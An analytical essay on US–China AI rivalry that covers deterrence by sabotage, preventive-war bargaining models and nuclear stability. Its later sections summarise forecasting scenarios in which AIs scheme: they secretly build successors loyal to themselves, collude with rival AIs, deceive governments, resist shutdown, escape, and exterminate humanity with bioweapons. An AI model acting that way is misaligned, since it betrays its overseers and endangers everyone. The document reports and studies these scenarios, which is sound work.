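Delaney's list of what China might do is harsher. It includes hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or blow up data centres, and frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers. It then escalates to conventional missile strikes, followed by tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure. The most severe step is to set off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the United States. Delaney thinks the likelihood falls steeply as the steps become more severe.

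Even the covert steps carry a risk of war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's hackers had already compromised its systems. Both sides may then expect to win, which is another case of Fearon's problem of private information.

### Moving the targets away from cities

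During the Cold War the superpowers put missile silos far from large cities. Hendrycks and colleagues call this principle "city avoidance" and want to apply it to AI by building the largest data centres in remote areas. They also propose inspections, partly so that an attacker doesn't mistake a data centre that only runs consumer services for a dangerous project. Delaney adds that the sites should be separate from critical civilian and military infrastructure.

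Building data centres far from cities would do a lot to protect people from explosions. A missile that hits a data centre in a desert will probably kill some of the staff, while one that misses its target in a suburb could kill whole families. But distance doesn't protect people who rely on the data centre's computing or share its electricity supply. Power plants become targets on the third step of the ladder, before anyone has fired a missile. If a plant near a remote data centre also feeds the public grid, an attack on it could cut off power to homes, hospitals and water pumps in a distant city. The outage might last a long time if the attack damaged large transformers, which Hendrycks and colleagues note are slow to replace. Attacking a data centre with its own power supply would put the public at much less risk, so separation from the grid may matter to civilians as much as distance from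 cities.

Computing is harder to separate. One company's data centres may train models, answer customers' questions and run software for banks and hospitals. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter AI research by large fleets of AIs, and those AIs could run on the same kind of chips as a commercial chatbot. Inspectors could record what a site was doing on the day they came, but if the owner can later switch the chips from one task to the other, a nervous rival has a reason to attack consumer data centres too.

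In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe say that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by giving it distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. This might spare some civilian systems in an ordinary war. It would help less under MAIM, because the project a rival fears may belong to a commercial laboratory whose AI has no military label.

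Building data centres away from cities also stops protecting civilians against attacks near the top of the escalation ladder. An electromagnetic pulse over a continent would disable hospitals as well as data centres, wherever they stood. Attackers have already hit data centres, in the 2026 Iran war.

Civilians would be safest if hacking alone could stop a project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. For this reason, Delaney suggests that a government which prefers MAIM to a race should not aim for "level 5", the highest standard of cybersecurity. With weaker security, however, foreign spies could steal the model. One defender of MAIM, commenting on an essay by Wildeford and Delaney, counts such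 theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the rivals. Theft hurts no bystanders directly, but a stolen model may later leak to people who would use it for terrorism.

### Seeing the danger in time

MAIM requires each government to know roughly how far its rival's AI has advanced. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, were among the first to object that governments won't know this. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr describes the three RAND researchers' worry that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and could easily misread what it saw. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that developers might hide data centres underground or spread training over many sites. Even if developers worked in the open, outsiders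 could struggle to judge how dangerous the AI was.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this is circular. A threat works only if the country making it can tell when its rival has done what the threat is meant to deter, but the country may need inspections to find that out. It could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, but that would amount to blackmail and put more civilians at risk.

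Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that fear of a hidden breakthrough would exist anyway. They expect spies to supply the first information, because company security is weak, and formal verification to come later. This partly answers MIRI, because a government with a good source inside a laboratory doesn't need an inspector to make its first threat. But spies can only report what developers know, and MIRI notes that developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do.

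In a slow takeoff, this uncertainty could last for years. Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before human-level AI, and argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage, in the same RAND collection, disagrees because speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. A slow takeoff gives rivals more time to set up inspections, but also more occasions to misjudge each other.

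### Where the red line is

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a developer can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify attacking it. Critics call this "salami slicing". Hendrycks proposes a red line at what MAIM's defenders call an intelligence recursion, when thousands of AIs carry out AI research without human help.

MIRI thinks this would be too late. If a recursion took only days or weeks, a rival might not notice and respond in time. The recursion would also have no obvious start date, because AI already assists researchers and does a little more of their work with each new model. Google DeepMind's two accounts of its progress in late 2026 would have left an analyst in Beijing unsure whether the laboratory had crossed the line.

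Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. If talks fail to make the limits clear, an early act of sabotage can serve as a warning.

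The comparison with infrastructure is only partly convincing. A country that blacks out a power grid knows it has done something hostile, but a company that automates another tenth of its research may think it is just doing business. If one government warns another by attacking a power plant, it also harms the people who lose their electricity. MIRI would prefer to set the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Foreign governments could monitor this far more easily, but the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

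### Whether sabotage would stop a project, or start a war

Rehman and colleagues doubt that either country could carry out the threat. Mazarr says neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks may not be enough either. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers can also restore the last version of a model saved before the sabotage. In the simulated crises that MIRI's David Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed AI development but never stopped it.

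The incentives are also a problem. Rehman and colleagues say that a country that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. If so, it may as well race and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful. The racing country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning and fortified its data centres, others would at least know its intentions.

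Deterrence works only if the threatened state would rather halt than race, though. It might prefer to halt if its rival halts too, and Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably accept limits on its own projects. Otherwise, the attacker has to make racing worse for the threatened state. MIRI thinks the attacker would probably have to threaten broader punishment, including attacks on non-AI targets, because sabotage only delays a project. This would take the attacker to the fifth step of the ladder, where placing data centres in remote areas no longer protects civilians.

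The victim may also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or on knowing who carried out an attack, because the sabotage itself removes the threat. They compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But this doesn't address the risk that the victim will retaliate, and unlike Iran, both China and the United States have nuclear weapons.

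Uncertainty about who was responsible could even put bystanders at greater risk. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's coding style and methods in a cyberattack. A victim fooled by the imitation might retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see a rival's AI improving itself very quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war (one meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later) if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI. A balance between the United States and China would not remove that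 danger.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Mazarr's most fundamental objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be able and ready to disable the other's project with a first strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM and nuclear deterrence differ in structure. They say that they drew the parallel to explain the idea, that nuclear deterrence has itself survived imperfect conditions, and that MAIM need only hold for some years until states have built something more stable. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that MAIM fails to copy the nuclear case, but it also makes the long nuclear peace weak evidence that MAIM would keep the peace. A president with submarines at sea can wait to find out whether a radar warning is false,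 because the submarines will still be there afterwards, but one who waits to find out whether a rival's AI has started to improve itself may lose the chance to stop it.

### Restraint and resilience instead

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" to reduce the need for haste. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and back this with openness and visible restraint in using AI. The United States would also watch foreign AI closely and invest enough not to fall far behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, which means hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure, and preparing society to keep functioning during cyberattacks and other disasters.

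*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, April 2026) proposes a related plan. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI of roughly human-level ability across most tasks. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack is to absorb it and respond afterwards. The plan is to make the American AI industry harder to knock out and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. The priority is to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave leaders as many options as possible. The plan does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

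In Fearon's terms, resilience reduces the advantage of striking first. A country has less reason to attack a rival's data centres in a crisis if the attack would achieve little, or if the country could survive for a while with inferior AI. Both sides then have more time to check their information and negotiate.

Mazarr can be this patient because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, rather than in a sudden leap. If he is wrong, the plan has a serious weakness, because the commitment problem would undermine any promise of restraint and intact data centres would not save a rival whose AI was hopelessly behind. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a secretive race between well-protected projects would cause panic. A government that saw its rival burying data centres might not believe that the purpose was defensive.

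The effect on civilians depends on what a government chooses to protect. Dispersing AI across many ordinary data centres makes it harder to destroy but could put more targets near people's homes, which city avoidance is meant to prevent. Spare transformers, backup power for hospitals and practice running water systems by hand would help the public whether the attack came from a state, a terrorist or an AI. They would also be useful if Mazarr is wrong about how superintelligence will arrive.

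## RAND's studies of preventive attack and nuclear deterrence

How much a country should spend on such precautions depends partly on how likely its rivals are to attack its AI programme. RAND, an American policy research organisation, published several studies of this question in 2025. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether states would go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. They assume rapid progress towards AGI and examine only its political consequences.

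A preventive attack differs from a pre-emptive one, which a state launches because it believes its rival is about to strike. The victim of a preventive attack may have no hostile plans.

Burdette and Demelash use three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to war, and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from gaining one. The later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion, but it compares preventive attacks, whereas the working paper compared preventive wars. Sabotage or a single missile strike can be a preventive attack without leading to war, so people who live near a data centre may be less safe than the low probability of war suggests.

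Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables that the study uses to judge the danger:

- the expected shift in the balance of power;
- how well the available kinds of attack would work;
- what they would cost;
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, including the demands it might make once it is stronger.

The danger of a preventive attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and those gains to last. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

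### Fighting now or bargaining later

For example, suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. One has an even chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. That state can therefore expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a war now. It expects its rival to reach AGI next year, after which its own chance of winning would fall to 5%. The rival would then expect 95 − 10 = 85 from a war, so it would leave the state no more than 15 in a peaceful deal. Because 40 is more than 15, the state does better to fight now than to wait.

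Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* explains that states will settle peacefully once a shift in power is over, because war would still cause losses on both sides. The declining state attacks early because it expects that settlement to be bad for it. In the example, the state gains 25 points more from war than from waiting, which is the fall in its chance of winning (45 points) minus the two sides' combined losses from fighting (20). A fall of less than 20 points would not justify a war.

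Now suppose there is a chance r that the rival retaliates with nuclear weapons, and that the attacker would lose 200 if it did. War today is then worth 40 − 200r. This equals 15, the value of waiting, when r is 12.5%, so the state should wait if the risk is any higher. If the attacker would lose 1,000, any risk above 2.5% would deter it.

These figures are based on the assumptions that the breakthrough is certain, that a victory today would permanently settle the dispute, that the two sides divide the prize only once, and that waiting carries no nuclear risk. They are also based on the most generous deal the rival would accept later. If the rival would instead leave the state nothing, the threshold rises from 12.5% to 20%.

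The least realistic assumption is that the rival is certain to reach AGI. If it fails, the odds stay even and the state could get up to 60 from a deal. With a 40% chance of a breakthrough, waiting is worth up to 42 on average, so the state should wait even if its rival has no nuclear weapons. With a 60% chance, waiting is worth at most 33 and the state should attack. Nobody can forecast AGI well enough to tell these cases apart. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* (geopolitical risks in a race to AGI) warns that uncertainty might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks.

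Limited attacks are much easier to justify than wars. Suppose trying to sabotage the rival's project reduces the state's expected payoff by 1, while success would raise it from 15 to 60. A 3% chance of success is then enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Mueller, one of the RAND researchers who criticised MAIM, makes the general point in Kreps and colleagues, the essay collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House published in September 2025. A tiny chance of success may not deter an attacker who would lose almost nothing by trying. Covert sabotage is especially hard to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

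### Why a monopoly might be the likelier motive

In this simple model, a state has exactly as much to gain from preserving a monopoly as from preventing one. A state that already has AGI and a 95% chance of winning expects a payoff of 85 from a war today. Once its rival catches up and the odds are even, it can expect at most 60, so the difference is again 25.

If states are more likely to fight for a monopoly they already have, there is probably another reason. A state with AGI has seen the technology work, while a state that fears a rival's future monopoly is relying on a forecast. The state with AGI may also have better means of attack and may hope that AGI will protect it from retaliation. On the other hand, it is already in a strong position, so it can be cautious. Winter-Levy, one of two Carnegie Endowment researchers whom Rodriguez interviewed in November 2025, notes that the United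 States never used its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders didn't think the public would tolerate it.

A monopoly may also not last long enough to be worth a war. Vaynman and Volpe, in the RAND collection, expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time, and any lead to be so uncertain that it discourages dramatic action. Mueller assumes that armies and economies will need more than a few years to absorb AGI. If so, a three-month lead like the current one could vanish before it changed the military balance. A much longer lead, or much faster adoption, would bring back the danger that Burdette and Demelash describe.

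### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

The nuclear threshold in the example matters only if the attacker cannot destroy the rival's weapons first. Fearon, whose 1995 theory of war underlies much of this debate, argues in the same collection that AGI is very unlikely to give an attacker that ability. It would have to enable either a first strike that eliminated every weapon or a nearly perfect defence against any that survived.

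Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could pick out faint signals in data from thousands of sensors, while underwater drones patrolled the gaps between them. But Winter-Levy points out to Rodriguez that a defender could confuse the search by playing recordings of submarine noise underwater. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that missed even one submarine would probably fail.

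Mobile missile launchers are more exposed. China parades many of its launchers through Beijing, which gives other countries plenty of pictures for training AI to recognise them. The United States probably also collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. AI could therefore shrink the search area by orders of magnitude. Lalwani, the other guest, replies that the defender can hang nets over roads, build dummy launchers and move the real ones at night or under cloud.

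Cyberattacks may be a better way to prevent retaliation. A bunker 700 metres underground may survive a missile, but its occupants still need a network to send orders. Fearon proposes defending these networks by isolating them much more strictly from outside systems. He also thinks a cyberattack would probably disrupt them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications came back.

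Missile defence also can't stop nuclear bombs that arrive by other means. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory and hide them there, much as smugglers move huge quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders. He also passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

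Fearon admits that his argument would fail against an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five worst problems. He objects to debates in which one side can invent a new power for AGI whenever the other side finds a defence. Some limits should apply to any AI. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose between plans of attack, no AI can know the choice before the order goes out.

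Nuclear weapons also make losing the race less frightening. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An AGI-driven boom in the United States or China would not change that. In the example, suppose the rival would still face a 15% chance of losing 200 to nuclear retaliation after its breakthrough. A war would then be worth only 85 − 30 = 55 to the rival, which leaves up to 45 for the weaker state. That is more than the 40 the weaker state would get by fighting today, so it has good reason to wait, even if it could attack now without risk of retaliation.

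Delaney, by contrast, thinks that if only one country develops superintelligence, it will probably dominate the rest. Fearon's best argument against this is that no country can rehearse a disarming strike, however clever its AI is. His confidence that threatened states will adapt in time seems less well founded.

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than states can protect their weapons. If AI needed two years to make mobile launchers easy to find, and a government needed five to replace them with submarines, the country would be vulnerable for three years. Such gaps are less likely in a slow takeoff, but they can still occur if the bureaucracy moves slowly. The defender may not know it is vulnerable, because a rival that gets better at analysing its existing satellite data leaves no visible trace. New sensors spread across the ocean would be much easier to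 notice. Nets and decoys are useful for closing such a gap because they would take far less time to deploy than submarines.

Some countermeasures would create new dangers. Fearon mentions missiles that receive no further instructions after launch, and concedes that they would be dangerous. A government that fired one because of a false alarm could not call it back. A bomb hidden near a foreign port might deter an attack for decades, but the people living there would bear the risk that it exploded by accident or that criminals found it. So AI could make nuclear weapons more dangerous for civilians even if deterrence never failed.

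### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that stability depends less on how close AGI is than on what decision-makers expect from it. The collection's editors infer from this that fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if AI could never make such a strike work.

Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, shares most of Fearon's scepticism. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that armies already vary their tactics so that opponents can't predict them. Even a perfect strategist would often lose to such an enemy, and an AI that reasoned very well on average might still have blind spots an opponent could exploit. Weisiger therefore thinks preventive war over AGI is unlikely unless leaders believe exaggerated claims about its immediate effects.

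Fearon doubts that a false belief would often lead to a planned nuclear strike, since few leaders would think the gains worth the risk. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. If both governments had also heard that AI could find hidden missiles, each would have less reason to wait.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes that a leader who understands how powerful AI might become could be more willing to attack a rival over it. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential, but concedes that the American government has fairly little influence on expectations compared with AI companies, which attract investment by promising enormous change. Keeping leaders ignorant would also be risky. A government that ignored AI for years and then suddenly understood it would see the whole shift in power at once,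 and large, sudden shifts are the most likely to provoke an attack.

China's leaders may not feel threatened in the way many American writers assume. Mueller suggests they might let the United States reach AGI first, then copy it and try to put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI. In either case, spying would serve them better than a missile attack.

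Where a threat does exist, Mueller sees three ways to discourage an attack. A state can protect its AI industry so that attacks are likely to fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or offer its rival enough reassurance and benefits to make peace more attractive. These methods can conflict. For example, a rival may be reassured that it could disable a country's data centres if it had to, and hardening them removes that reassurance.

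Making a threat of retaliation more believable can also endanger civilians. Mueller notes that a state can do this by placing likely targets near civilian populations, because an attack that killed many people would be harder to leave unanswered. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the opposite, keeping likely targets away from cities. If the threat failed to prevent an attack, the people living near the targets would be the first to die.

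### A long period of doubt or a fast race

Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether slower AI progress would make war less likely. Kreps bases her case for a faster, more open race on the security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself looks like a threat to another. Secrecy about AI makes defensive measures harder to tell from threats.

Kreps also hopes that AGI will reduce the danger. Rival governments could use it to simulate the effects of a blockade or economic sanctions, and might avoid a war if their forecasts agreed. They would not need to share their systems, only rules for testing them and presenting the results. But a government could use the same forecasts to choose the best moment to attack. Kreps acknowledges that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. And the forecasts would become available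 only after the uncertain period that she considers most dangerous.

The disagreement is partly about dates. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would allow a very long period of doubt. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Google DeepMind's heavy use of AI to write its code fits Brundage's timetable better. If Brundage is right, the period of doubt that worries Kreps will be short, but governments will have little time to prepare for what follows. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and strategic thinking, while AI could transform the military situation within weeks or months.

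Brundage also worries about a "flash war", named after the 2010 stock market flash crash. Automated systems on each side would react to one another so quickly that they would do serious damage before any human understood what was happening. Hotlines between leaders might be too slow to stop it.

Mueller, by contrast, thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. But in those past crises, people had at least some time to talk and change their minds, so the evidence is much weaker for armed forces that let machines respond to machines. Governments could reduce the risk of accidental war by keeping automated systems out of decisions to attack, even if they did nothing to slow AI research.

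In the bargaining model, a slow takeoff makes preventive war less likely. Suppose the prize is ten yearly payments of 10, fighting costs the weaker state 10, and its chance of winning a war will fall from 50% to 45% over the next year. War today would get it 40. Its rival can instead offer it all of this year's payment. If the state accepts and still fights next year, it gets 10 now and a 45% chance of the remaining 90, minus the cost of fighting. That comes to 40.5, so it does slightly better by waiting. If its chance of winning will instead drop to 5% within the year, it can get at most 24.5 by waiting, so it attacks now.

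So a rival that grows stronger slowly can keep the peace by making concessions each year. The leading country would have to be willing to make them, however, and might find them hard to defend to its own voters. Both sides would also need to agree roughly on how fast the balance was shifting. A government that wrongly expected a sudden breakthrough would reject the concessions and attack, even during a slow takeoff. Kreps's concern about secrecy applies most strongly here, and it suggests that slow progress is safer only if rivals can see that it is slow.

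### Conflicts that nuclear weapons would not prevent

Even if second-strike capability survives, AI could make some wars more likely. Fearon compares a war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the one that cares more about the issue may outbid a stronger opponent. The bids can include limited nuclear strikes. Fearon lists Taiwan and Kashmir among the places where such a contest could occur, and the people living there would have no say in how much risk each side accepts.

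Nuclear weapons also do much less to protect countries that don't have them and territory that a nuclear power considers marginal. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors and drones can find them. Weisiger adds that both sides would quickly destroy each other's AI-equipped weapons, so success would depend on how fast factories could replace them. This makes a quick conquest less likely, but a stalemate may last for years and do civilians more harm in the end.

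Fearon expects AGI to do more damage by giving individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction. States have some reason not to release a disease that could infect their own people, but some of the world's eight billion people would release it anyway. The United States and China both have an interest in preventing this, but Fearon warns that they would find it much harder than limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, because wide access to biological research has enormous benefits and forbidden work is difficult to detect. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race and finds that including dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation in the model could create conditions for cooperation.

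## Two written scenarios of American and Chinese AIs in conflict

RAND's researchers mostly discuss what would make a government attack. Other writers have described year by year what might happen next. The best-known of these stories, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), has two endings. The American and Chinese AIs make peace in both, but in one they then kill nearly everybody. Kokotajlo, the lead author, has also argued that a modest lead could be decisive. He had left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). A much shorter story by the military theorist Ben Zweibelson ends in a war that lasts a few hours and ruins the technology people depend on.

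### How close *AI 2027* comes to war

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. In February 2027, China steals OpenBrain's best model. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has moved 40% of its AI computing power to a heavily protected site with no outside connections. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

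By August, AIs dominate OpenBrain's research. China is two months behind and has 10% of the world's AI computing power, while American companies have 70%. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. Hawks in Beijing want to act against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. China wants an arms control treaty because it is losing, but American diplomats aren't interested.

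In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest AI, Agent-4, may be misaligned. A committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using it. The vote is 6–4 to carry on in the "race" ending and 6–4 to slow down in the "slowdown" ending.

### The race ending

Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. China's leader now fears that America could use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese researchers have convinced him that misalignment is also a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the President turns him down because America is winning.

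If Burdette and Demelash are right, this should be one of the most dangerous moments in the story, because China expects to lose a lot of power quickly and has just failed to get a deal. Yet China doesn't attack. Fear of nuclear retaliation might explain this, but the story moves quickly to 2028, when AIs are advising both governments.

By then DeepCent has its own AI, DeepCent-2, which is also misaligned. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two have different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is building terrifying weapons and preparing for a nuclear first strike, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. No war breaks out, but frightened commanders stop insisting on human control of weapons, and both governments let AI run new industrial zones. By the end of the year these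 zones are producing a million robots a month, which gives the AIs an army.

In 2029 the two countries agree to end their arms build-up, use AI peacefully, and replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will have no rival. Consensus-1 is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but it serves the goals of the two misaligned AIs, which "didn't want to have to fight each other".

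People lose their jobs but live very well for a while, with a generous income and cures for most diseases. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 needs the land, so it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off and builds a series of more transparent models. As a result, it loses its lead. By December 2027 the two sides have AIs of similar ability, but OpenBrain has five times as much computing power, so China expects to fall behind for good. It wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if America refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate. Neither government wants to look weak or trusts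 the other to comply, so they agree to none of these.

In February 2028 OpenBrain's AI warns the President that continuing to race could lead to war, possibly nuclear war, and proposes a compromise. The President chooses to race. He hopes that China won't fight, and that if it does, escalation will be slow enough for him to make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts the American AI, Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China, and negotiates a deal. Safer-4, which is loyal to its American overseers, gets most of the resources in space because the American side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of those resources. China's leaders see only a decoy treaty that appears to give both countries nearly everything they want, while Safer-4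 reports the whole deal to the White House.

Neither AI trusts the other, so they design Consensus-1 to enforce the treaty, along with chips that can run nothing else. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so neither can gain much by cheating halfway through. Consensus-1 is a version of the joint successor that Dai and others have proposed as a way for AIs to make binding promises.

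Most people do well in this ending. Poverty disappears even in developing countries, although inequality soars and a tiny group controls the AIs. Around 2030, protests in China turn into a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years, and elections follow. Other countries join a world government that America controls. Nobody asks the Chinese public about any of this, though many of them might welcome it.

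In both endings, the public would see much the same peace deal, with a treaty, new chips and a new AI called Consensus-1. Whether billions of people survive depends on whether one of the negotiating AIs cares about them. Avoiding war saves both AIs' hardware, but human deaths don't matter to either AI if neither values human life. A deal can even be worse for people than a war, because the two AIs stop being rivals, and a rival might have had a reason to side with humans.

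### A version with a drone strike

The slowdown ending makes it easy to shut Agent-4 off. Kokotajlo later called this a flaw, since a capable misaligned AI would probably resist. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Steven Veld changes this assumption and also gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors. (The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*.)

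In Veld's story, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it, then escapes from China and offers itself to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran. It also helps terrorists and criminal gangs, partly because desperate governments will give it more power. In December 2027, an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and then stops.

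Agent-4 and its Chinese ally had put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and much of that chance depended on turning humans against each other. When America doesn't escalate, they offer the American AI, Elara-3, a deal. They would probably lose a war, but they get three-quarters of space between them because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. Their indifference to human life helps them bargain, much as it would help Turchin and Denkenberger's hostage-takers.

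For the first few months, enforcing the peace means shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, which throws the economy into disarray, and watching closely for hidden laboratories. Kokotajlo found the outcome a little too optimistic and thought a third world war was also possible, though he noted that similar deals often happen in his group's role-playing exercises.

### The dates

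The year in the title was the authors' single most likely year for superhuman AI, but their median was later. In a July 2025 note, they made their forecast for a superhuman coder about a year and a half later. They have since reversed part of that change. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new median dates for when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

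In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in the scenario. At 75%, the same milestone would arrive in mid-2027. The group also admitted that China doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario has it doing in mid-2026. This miss matters more to the danger of war, because a government that hasn't yet made AI its top priority is less likely to fight over it, though that could change quickly.

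FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timelines, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. It also argued that commercial success might matter more to companies than the race to AGI. A company that uses its computing power to serve customers has less left for the runaway research that frightens Beijing in the story. Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* in 2025 that the forecast didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence.

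### Zweibelson's twelve hours

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an essay for Marine Corps University Press, opens with a story of a few paragraphs. OpenAI announces early AGI in late 2026, and China follows in 2027, partly through theft. New Western policies forbid any AGI to harm a human of any nationality. Three years of extraordinary prosperity and war preparations follow. By 2030 the American AGI has built defences that can stop any incoming missile, and it begs for control of the armed forces, saying only it can stop a Chinese attack.

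It gets that control on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours, the Chinese AGI judges that it is almost certainly under threat and attacks. The two AGIs destroy each other, and within hours almost all advanced technology stops working, leaving people with the technology of the seventeenth century. Neither country knows who won.

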